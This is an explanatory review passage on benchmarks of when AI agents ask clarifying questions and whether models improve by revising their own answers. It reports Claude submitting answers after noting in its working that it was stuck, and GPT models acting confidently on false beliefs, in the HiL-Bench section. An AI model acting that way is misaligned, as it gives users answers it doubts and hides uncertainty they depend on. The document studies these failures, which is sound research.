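MT-InfoSeek's general-knowledge test is the game of Twenty Questions, which has no fixed list of facts to ask about. The paper therefore scores each question by its expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer will reduce entropy, the measure of uncertainty introduced earlier:

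expected information gain = entropy before the question − average entropy after the answer

With eight equally likely animals, the entropy is 3 bits. A question that splits them into two groups of four leaves 2 bits whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. A question that singles out one animal, such as "Is it a penguin?", gains only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no.

Asking informative questions wasn't enough to win. When different models in the paper received the same finished set of questions and answers, stronger models named the hidden object more often, so some failures came from using the answers badly.

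Information gain is also a limited measure of usefulness because it counts how far a question narrows down what might be true, even if the answer wouldn't change what anyone should do. By this measure, asking for the driver's middle name gains plenty of information.

### The cost of not knowing

A sufficient set also measures usefulness only coarsely, because a fact is either in the set or not. The same is true of precision and recall, and of Ask-F1, which HiL-Bench calculates from them. But one missing fact may make a delivery schedule impossible while another adds two minutes to it. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in areas such as vehicle routing, staffing and production.

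The agent receives a short request and a set of incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has several facts about today that the records don't show. The agent can question the operator and run optimisation software before it submits a plan. A judging program then checks the plan against the true conditions. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice, but the main score depends on the first plan, and the agent is told this in advance.

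A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Otherwise its loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to a maximum of 1:

ℓ(x; θ) = min{1, (f(x; θ) − z(θ)) / |z(θ)|}

Here x is the plan, θ is the problem, f(x; θ) is the plan's cost, and z(θ) is the lowest possible cost.

An agent that doesn't know whether a hidden fact h holds has to choose one plan for two possible problems, one without h and one with it. The value of asking about h is the loss that even the safest plan risks:

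Δ(h) = minₓ max{ℓ(x; θ without h), ℓ(x; θ with h)}

This is called minimax regret. For each plan, the solver takes the larger of the two losses, then looks for the plan where that loss is smallest.

Suppose the shortest schedule is 100 km long and keeps a van out until 11:30, while the shortest schedule that brings it back by 10:00 is 120 km long. The agent doesn't know whether the van has to be back by 10:00.

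| Plan | Loss if the van can return late | Loss if it must be back by 10:00 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 120 km | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The longer plan is the safest and risks a loss of 0.20, which is the regret of not knowing the return time. If the 100 km schedule already brought the van back by 10:00, the regret would be zero, because the same plan would be best either way.

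### Two return times that sound alike

In one Ask2Decide task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. The records allow vehicle 1 to return as late as 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, this fact has a regret of 0.353, meaning the earlier return makes the best schedule 35.3% longer. The regret is only 0.007 for an agent that already knows all the other hidden facts.

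Conversely, an unwritten rule that limits rides to 25 minutes has zero regret for an agent that knows only the records, but a regret of 0.141 for one that knows everything else. The value of a question therefore depends on what the agent has already learned. An agent that ranked its questions once, using only the records, would assign no value to asking about the ride limit.

Vehicle 2 also has a new return time, 10:40, which sounds as important as vehicle 1's but doesn't affect which schedule is best. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin. Twins help show whether an agent chooses its questions well. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins at the same rate, while one that works out what could change the plan should learn relevant facts more often than twins.

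A fact can reduce profit without affecting which plan is best. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. But the best blend stays the same, so an agent that knows all the other facts has zero regret if it doesn't know this price. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it has a regret of 0.093.

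### What four models asked

Tang and colleagues ran each task with the hidden facts available only from the operator, and again with full information. The table shows the average results. The last two columns count the facts the operator disclosed before the first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss with all facts | Loss when it had to ask | First plans that couldn't be carried out | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
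|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly perfect when it had all the facts, so its main weakness was finding them. Almost all of its 0.60 loss came from plans that couldn't be carried out. Each task has about three relevant facts, and missing one can ruin a plan, so learning half of them is often little better than learning none.

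The three models that asked regularly learned relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins, and the operator had volunteered some of those facts. When Tang and colleagues counted only facts the agent had asked about, GPT-6.1 Sol's rates were 39% for relevant facts and 27% for twins. This preference is uncertain because there were so few tasks. When volunteered facts are included, GPT-6.1 Sol's 95% intervals are 42% to 63% for relevant facts and 30% to 53% for twins.

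Asking more questions didn't help on a group of 17 larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. Its loss was 0.88, compared with 0.07 when it had all the facts. In principle, the agent could have used its optimisation software to choose better questions. For example, it could have checked whether an earlier return for vehicle 2 would change the schedule, and skipped the question if it wouldn't. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions by regret in this way but haven't tested it.

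The benchmark is harder than many real jobs because the operator answers only questions about specific things. This rule stops a model from uncovering every hidden fact at once by asking "Any other constraints?" But a sensible planner would ask a real dispatcher that question, and would often get a useful answer. The losses therefore measure how well models choose specific questions, and may overstate how badly they would do with a helpful colleague.

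The final plans were much better than the first ones, but they are a weaker measure of how well an agent asks questions. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator had rejected its plans. An agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, and often which part of the plan to change.

### How people answer

An agent's score also depends on how the operator replies. Tang and colleagues recruited 19 people to play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. The participants had notes on the hidden facts and could see whether each plan would work. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, they rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model with the same notes and an ordinary prompt did this in only 7% of its replies. Other studies have also found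 simulated users too cooperative.

This difference led to more unworkable first plans with the ordinary simulated operator than with people (48.5% of sessions versus 32.9%), but slightly fewer unworkable final plans after revisions (6.1% versus 7.6%). The simulated operator's fuller corrections made a bad plan easier to repair.

Tang and colleagues then built a simulated operator, CalOp, that imitates the participants, and used it for the four-model comparison. For each message, a program first selects a reaction, using the rates at which people accepted, rejected, hinted or corrected. A language model then selects the facts that the agent asked about and, in a second call, writes a reply of the chosen length. CalOp withheld the correcting fact after 48% of wrong plans, close to the human rate. Across 11 measures of how operators reply, its average distance from people was 0.213, compared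 with 0.395 for the ordinary simulation. That comparison includes some of the replies used to calibrate CalOp, so it may make CalOp look closer to people than it is.

The main finding holds with either simulated operator. DeepSeek's first plan was unworkable on 14 of 24 tasks with the ordinary operator and 16 with CalOp, but on only one or two when the operator supplied all the facts at the start.

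The benchmark is unfinished, and Tang and colleagues plan to update it. Each model in the main comparison attempted each task only once per condition, so small differences between models may be chance. The human participants weren't professional dispatchers or staff managers, and an optional helper could point them to the relevant note. Most importantly, they were given the questions to answer and didn't have to choose them, so nobody yet knows whether a human planner would find the facts that GPT-6.1 Sol missed.

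## Do agents stop to ask while they work?

In Ask2Decide, the agent knows from the start that it may need to question the operator before it plans. In longer jobs, a request may look complete until the agent has started work. The wholesaler's request for a delivery schedule omits finishing times, which the agent can expect to find in the staff file. It can't see that one of them is missing until it opens the file. By then it may have assigned half the stops, and the easiest way to carry on is to assume the missing time is six o'clock.

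HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues published in April 2026, tests agents on gaps of this sort. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, and half are questions that the agent answers by querying a database. Trained annotators planted 1,131 gaps in them, of three types:

- **Missing information (42%).** A question asks about "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines how quick.
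- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A question asks about "countries in the Middle East", a list that people draw up differently.
- **Contradictions (22%).** A request asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Trinh and colleagues required each gap to have one exact answer that the agent could neither find nor guess, and learning one answer could not reveal another. They kept only tasks that reference models almost never passed without asking, so the missing facts were necessary to pass. To confirm that these facts were also sufficient, they required at least one model to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

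To check that the gaps emerge during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the question tool but no access to the databases or the business rules. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had that access. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

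### Scoring the questions

The agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't resolve something itself. If it asks about a planted gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise the tool returns "irrelevant question". These fixed replies make the results repeatable. They also prevent the agent from getting all the missing information with one broad question, as the operator's rule does in Ask2Decide.

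Ask-F1 is the F1 score of the agent's questions, which combines their precision and recall. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them but asks 50 questions to do it. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%:

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) ≈ 0.145, or 14.5%

The table shows the results for four models. A model solved a task if at least one of three attempts passed.

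| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
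| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Trinh and colleagues give slightly different figures in their text, where the best pass rates are 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks, compared with 86–91% and 64–88% with full information. The drop is large in both sets of figures.

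Part of the reason is that an agent must resolve every gap to pass, so it can ask about most of what it needs and still fail most of its tasks. The database tasks have four gaps on average, and Claude resolved 61.2% of them. If its chance of resolving each gap were independent of the others, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual 39.3%.

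The two scores can also rank models differently. On software tasks, Claude had the best pass rate but the lowest Ask-F1, because about three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant, and irrelevant questions don't lower the pass rate.

### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors in more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models usually failed because they acted confidently on false beliefs. On database tasks, in 73–93% of their tool-use failures, they called the right tool with the wrong parameters. Giving them the tool for asking questions barely changed this pattern, because they rarely noticed they needed it.

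Claude noticed more often but didn't always act on what it noticed. In 45% of the failures that the grader classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote in its working that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. DeepSeek R1 similarly doubted that a school problem was solvable but still answered it.

Gemini had particular trouble judging whether its own database answers were correct. It often failed to finish these tasks without the question tool. When it had the tool, it finished more, and its remaining failures came more often from wrong actions. The tool didn't have this effect on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues describe the patterns as stable properties of each model family, but that description fits GPT and Claude better than Gemini.

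### Newer models

The pass rates have risen greatly since April. Trinh and colleagues' company, Scale AI, keeps a leaderboard for HiL-Bench. On 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder was first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. These appear to be pass rates over three attempts for both kinds of task combined, with margins of error of about four to five points.

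Some of the rise must come from something other than better models, because the same models now score higher than they did in April. Claude Opus 4.6 had a combined pass rate of about 24% then, and the leaderboard now lists it at 38.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from about 20% to 35.3%. But even compared with these newer figures, December's best models solve about twice as many tasks as April's best, so the original results no longer describe what leading models can do.

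An agent can hardly pass without finding the missing information, so a high pass rate shows that it finds it. The pass rate doesn't measure how selectively the agent asks, because it could be the same with four questions per task or fifty.

### The same model in another harness

All the leaderboard scores above come from one research harness, SWE-agent. Developers mostly use commercial harnesses, so *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of those on HiL-Bench tasks. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Both harnesses have their own tools for asking the user questions, but the agents seldom used them. Some harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code, which is when many of the gaps in the information appear.

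The researchers then rewrote the instructions and added a second question tool. Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code reached only 15%. Codex responded most to wording that said it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if it believed the code already contained the answer. Because each harness ran a different model, these results can't show whether the harness or the model caused the difference.

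*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) separates the two. It tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or compiling a report from access logs. Each task had a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

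Agents in the NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of the incomplete runs. With the same models, agents in Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw asked in only 8.5% to 10.7%. Average asking rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, mainly because of NullClaw. A developer can therefore change how often an agent asks by changing only the harness.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same model and harness's average result on the complete version of the task. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the answer supplies everything missing and that the agent loses nothing by learning it late. The table shows the results for missing information. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task and obeys its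 constraints.

| Missing information | Completed | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents often couldn't finish when the goal was missing, and answers to their questions would have helped a lot. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as usual but broke a rule every time. The small estimated gain implies that they asked in only about one in twenty of those runs.

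A score of zero for breaking an unstated rule is harsh, since the agent may have had no reason to suspect the rule existed. But agents also did badly with ambiguous constraints, completing 72.3% of those tasks and succeeding in 33.7%. Answers to the questions they asked would have added only about three points. An agent about to break a rule may see nothing wrong, so it may have less reason to ask than one that can't finish.

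The estimates also change which harness looks best. Across the six incomplete versions, Codex's success rate was 2.3 points higher than NullClaw's when nobody replied, but NullClaw led by 6.4 points in the estimates. A benchmark in which nobody answers the agent's questions would therefore favour the wrong harness for a user willing to reply.

### Searching again instead of asking

An agent that notices missing information may search for it instead of asking the user. This is sensible if the answer exists somewhere, but searching won't reveal which of two similar films a user has in mind. *When Search Agents Should Ask* examines the choice between searching and asking with DiscoBench, a set of 211 web-search tasks, most of them in Chinese. Each task is a chain of steps, and the chains contain 463 ambiguities or factual errors in total. Mistakes carry forward, so an agent that picks the wrong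 film will then look up the wrong director.

The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the tasks correctly, but 71.4% of the versions without the ambiguities. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8% with the ambiguities and 81.0% without them, so most of its difficulty came from the ambiguities rather than the searching.

Agents got past an ambiguous step 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked the simulated user, 56.5% when they guessed directly, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly before guessing. The paper suggests that the repeated searches often turned up several candidates, and that the agents guessed among them instead of asking the user.

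That is plausible, but the agents chose what to do at each step, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. They may have searched more at the harder steps, which could explain why they did slightly worse when they searched than when they guessed directly. The simulated user also had a clue for every ambiguity, which makes asking look especially effective.

The study also measures how often a model asks separately from how well it asks. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of its clarifications got it past the step. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and 60.7% of its clarifications succeeded. Agents noticed factual errors in a request more easily than ambiguous names or criteria, probably because search results contradict an error but offer a plausible match for an ambiguous name.

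### Which gaps do harm

Whether an agent should ask also depends on what will happen if it doesn't. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measure this directly. They delete one or two details from a complete task, run agents on the result several times, and sort the gaps by how the runs end:

- **Outcome-critical.** Every run fails.
- **Divergent.** The runs end differently, and at least one succeeds.
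- **Benign.** Every run succeeds, because the agent can infer what is missing.

Deleting information from a task sometimes leaves a different task that still makes sense. "Find all users aged 18 to 34" may become "Find all users", which an agent can do correctly without giving the user what they wanted. Pu and colleagues discard these cases because nothing in the request shows the agent that information is missing. Real users can also leave out information in this way, and a test of whether agents ask can't show how often that happens.

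The final set has 285 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. On the 100 that use a range of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% with complete instructions to 47% when details were missing. It rose to 78% when the model could ask a simulated user questions.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points on these tasks from being able to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Sonnet in 73%, and GPT-5.2 also asked more questions per run, so its gain per question was less than half of Sonnet's. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 gained more than Sonnet because it asked more readily. Its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing.

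Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases such as "the file". They report that this could be harder for agents than deleting the details, because a vague phrase encourages confident assumptions, while a missing detail is easier to notice. Huang and colleagues' estimates fit this explanation for goals. Agents succeeded less often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but Huang and colleagues estimate that agents would have done better with a missing goal than an ambiguous one if their questions had been answered.

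### What a late answer is worth

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) used 84 of Pu and colleagues' tasks to measure how much an answer helps at different points in the work. The researchers turned off the question tool and supplied the missing detail themselves, such as the file format, in a message with wording like "By the way, I should have mentioned". The message arrived after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with complete instructions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

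| Missing detail | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, software repairs | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, software repairs | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

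In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit had gone by 30%. The value of learning about a missing input, such as a file or data source, fell more gradually, although even an early answer recovered only about half of what the agents had lost. The faster decline for goals makes sense because the goal determines nearly everything the agent does, while a missing input affects only the steps that use it.

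Gulati and colleagues' detailed results don't support the broader claim in their abstract, that an answer after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than never asking. Late answers did coincide with worse results in the tool-use tasks, at 25% against 33%, but that result covers only 28 combinations of model and task. In the software repairs, even the latest answers were better than none. Some of those repairs took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which would hide some of the effect of timing.

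Late answers also waste work. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions that an agent took before it received the answer but didn't take in its runs with complete instructions. In a set of simulated office tasks, the share of these extra actions was zero when the answer came 10% of the way through and 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. In the software repairs, their average number rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on the waste, because an agent may learn something useful from an extra action.

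The researchers ran 100 sessions of the office tasks with each of three models to see when agents ask questions on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Both models that asked did so too late to clarify a goal, if the results from the tool-use tasks also apply to office tasks. The office tasks don't show whether they do, because agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, so the timing of a message about the goal made no clear difference. All three models are also about a year old, and nobody has repeated the study with the models that now lead HiL-Bench.

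### When a question costs more than it saves

Pu and colleagues name three drawbacks of asking more questions: a question interrupts the user, delays the work until the reply arrives, and can erode trust if the user thinks it unnecessary. More questions don't necessarily bring better information either. The agents in *From Questions to Decisions* learned facts that changed the plan only slightly more often than they learned facts that didn't.

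Pu and colleagues tested how an agent responds to these drawbacks by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user. In one version, the user was sitting beside it and waiting to answer. In another, the user was a busy executive, and the agent was told to make "a reasonable assumption" about minor details and interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The table shows the share of intermediate goals that the agent met over 300 runs.

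| Description of the user | Questions | Gain over not being able to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy but available for questions | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Agents asked 62 more questions with no description than with the executive and scored 6.6 points higher, or about one point for every nine extra questions. With the waiting user they asked another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 points, or about one for every 35. Each of these later questions added less to the score on average, although small differences between single sets of runs may be chance.

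The agent was also selective, asking an average of 0.99 questions per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, but 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was busy. Sonnet could therefore tell, to some extent, which gaps mattered, and a sentence about the user's time was enough to change how often it asked.

None of these studies puts a price on the user's time, so they can't determine how many questions are too many. The underlying comparison is simple, though. If an assumption has probability p of being wrong, a mistake costs L, and a question costs c, the agent should ask when:

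p × L > c

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the driver doesn't finish at six, and a missed fish delivery would cost £200. The expected loss from assuming six is £60, so a question that takes £5 of the wholesaler's time is well worth asking. If the agent doesn't know whether to list the stops by time or by street, and reprinting the schedule would cost £1, the expected loss is at most £1, so it should choose without asking. Regret, the measure used in Ask2Decide, can be used as the loss here, but it measures the worst case without accounting for how likely that case is.

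When the agent chooses without asking, it should tell the user what it assumed. A note such as "I have listed the stops by time" takes the wholesaler a few seconds to read and makes a wrong choice easy to correct. The note should come early if the assumption concerns the goal, since Gulati and colleagues' tool-use results suggest that a correction soon loses its value. Telling the user afterwards is a poor substitute for asking when the action is hard to undo or the agent may not have permission for it. For example, if a driver has already worked past the legal limit, telling the wholesaler doesn't undo the violation.

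HiL-Bench can't test this choice well, because it excludes every gap that an agent could safely fill with an assumption. LHAW does include benign gaps, but neither benchmark scores whether the agent told the user what it assumed.

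## Does a second look improve an answer?

When the agent rereads its delivery schedule, it may fix a double booking, but it may also move a stop that was already in the right place. Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model revising its own answer without new information, a tool result or a hint that the answer was wrong. Since 2023 they have disagreed about whether it does more good than harm.

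### How the dispute began

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model comment on its own draft and rewrite it up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks and three OpenAI models.

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. In the dialogue task, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but these are the shares of head-to-head comparisons won by the first reply and the revised one. If revision had made no difference, each would have won about 50%. In mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to at least 5 points, so the models could fix some errors they hadn't found.

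Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then examined two other methods that had produced large gains on reasoning tasks. Both used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues ran the revisions with and without this check. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised once without the check | Revised twice without the check |
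|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Without the check, GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its smaller losses may be due to chance. GPT-3.5's drop on the common-sense questions is far too large to be chance. The prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, and the wrong options in this test are often loosely relevant to the question, so the model could easily switch to one of them. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts on two other models, and these didn't improve the results either.

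### How a stopping signal leaks the answer

If a model may revise only its wrong answers, its score can't fall. Each new round of revision also reveals that the previous answer was wrong, which rules out one option on a multiple-choice test.

The common-sense questions have five options each. Suppose a program knows nothing about the subject and simply replaces every rejected answer with a random choice from the options left. Its first replacement is right one time in four. If that fails, its second is right one time in three. Over two rounds it therefore fixes half of the wrong answers:

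1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2

GPT-3.5 answered 75.8% of the questions correctly at first. Replacing its wrong answers at random would raise that score to 87.9%. With the stopping signal, it reached 89.7%, so nearly all of its apparent self-correction could have come from guessing again after learning that it was wrong.

### Weak first drafts and unequal budgets

Huang and colleagues found another problem in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, which asked for text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't clearly require all the words, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. *Self-Refine* had reported that revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

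A fair comparison also has to allow each method the same number of model calls. One round of feedback and revision takes three calls, including the first answer. Those calls could instead produce three separate answers, from which a program picks the most common. On school mathematics, this vote raised the score of a slightly older GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%, while a round of self-correction gave no gain.

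Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field and concluded that researchers had been answering three different questions as if they were one:

- Can a model improve its best first answer using only its own abilities?
- Can it do so with outside information, such as the result of running a program?
- Does revision give a better final answer than other methods of similar cost?

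If an experiment starts with a weak prompt, it can't show that revision helps, because a better prompt might have produced the same improvement without it. Nor can an experiment that uses the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, because nobody has that signal in real use. After setting such experiments aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks through prompting alone.

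They did find exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Revision also worked with reliable outside feedback, and after training on large collections of feedback. The later *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) was trained to find and fix faults in its own proofs. *Self-Refine* and its critics disagree less than their titles suggest, because both found that models had trouble detecting errors in their own reasoning.

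### Repairs and damage

A change in accuracy combines two effects. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and h the harm rate (the share of right answers that it makes wrong). Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the resulting change:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

The stopping signal described above sets h to zero, so revision can't lower accuracy. Without that signal, revision helps only if a is below the break-even accuracy, r / (r + h). A more accurate model starts with more right answers that revision could spoil and fewer wrong ones that it could fix.

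One of Zhang's examples shows how hard it is for revision to raise a score. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open reasoning model, first solved 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. When it revised its answers, it corrected 27 of the 99 wrong ones (27%) and spoiled 31 of the 1,220 right ones (2.5%). It finished with four fewer correct answers, even though the share of wrong answers it corrected was more than ten times the share of right answers it spoiled.

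*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. On logical satisfiability puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected its answers on 17.9% of all items and changed no right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 12.75% of all answers went from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

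These are shares of all items, so they need converting before they go into the formula. Haiku first got 35% of the BBEH questions right and 65% wrong. Its recovery rate was therefore 12.75/65, or 19.6%, and its harm rate 13.25/35, or 37.9%:

0.65 × 0.196 − 0.35 × 0.379 ≈ −0.005

Across 400 questions, Haiku repaired 51 wrong answers and spoiled 53 right ones, so its score fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%. The table gives the same calculation for Haiku's other question-answering tests. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

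| Test | First answer right | Revised answer right | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH, written answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% | 37% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |

A higher score after revision doesn't necessarily show good judgement. In the last row, Haiku's HLE score rose even though revision made 77% of its right answers wrong. Haiku had so few right answers to lose that simply choosing again could have produced a similar result. The increase was also too small to be statistically significant.

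### Where a second look helps

Satisfiability puzzles showed by far the clearest gains in the study. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the model has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding an answer can take a long search, since ten variables allow 1,024 combinations, but checking a proposed answer takes only one pass through the list.

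Stav and colleagues tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model on six benchmarks: satisfiability, BBEH, HLE and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through, so Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it on HLE, Wordle and Hangman. On BBEH and HLE, the models wrote a separate critique before revising. On the other benchmarks, they reviewed and revised their answers in a single step.

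All five models improved on satisfiability problems when they revised their answers. Mistral rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, DeepSeek from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision turned correct answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of all satisfiability items, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and HLE. When Stav and colleagues pooled the five models, revision gave a significant gain on every benchmark, but many individual gains were small.

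Across 23 types of BBEH task, revision tended to help more on tasks that two language models rated as easier to check or as needing more reasoning. The average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with checkability and 0.54 with reasoning. Revision raised scores by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying, but lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which need little reasoning and have no obvious test of correctness. The pattern is loose, however, as the largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic-grid puzzles, which the raters considered fairly hard to check.

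In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others, and no clue is clearly right. When asked to review its clue, Haiku replaced it in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro replaced 38.4% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.89 to 2.07. A model that changes its answer almost every time may be treating a request to review the answer as a request for a different one.

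The satisfiability result is impressive but not conclusive by the standards of Kamoi and colleagues. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt contained no correct answers or new constraints. But it told the model to go through the conditions one by one, which the first prompt didn't, so a better first prompt might have produced some of the gain. The study also didn't compare revision with a vote among several first answers.

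### Always, never or sometimes

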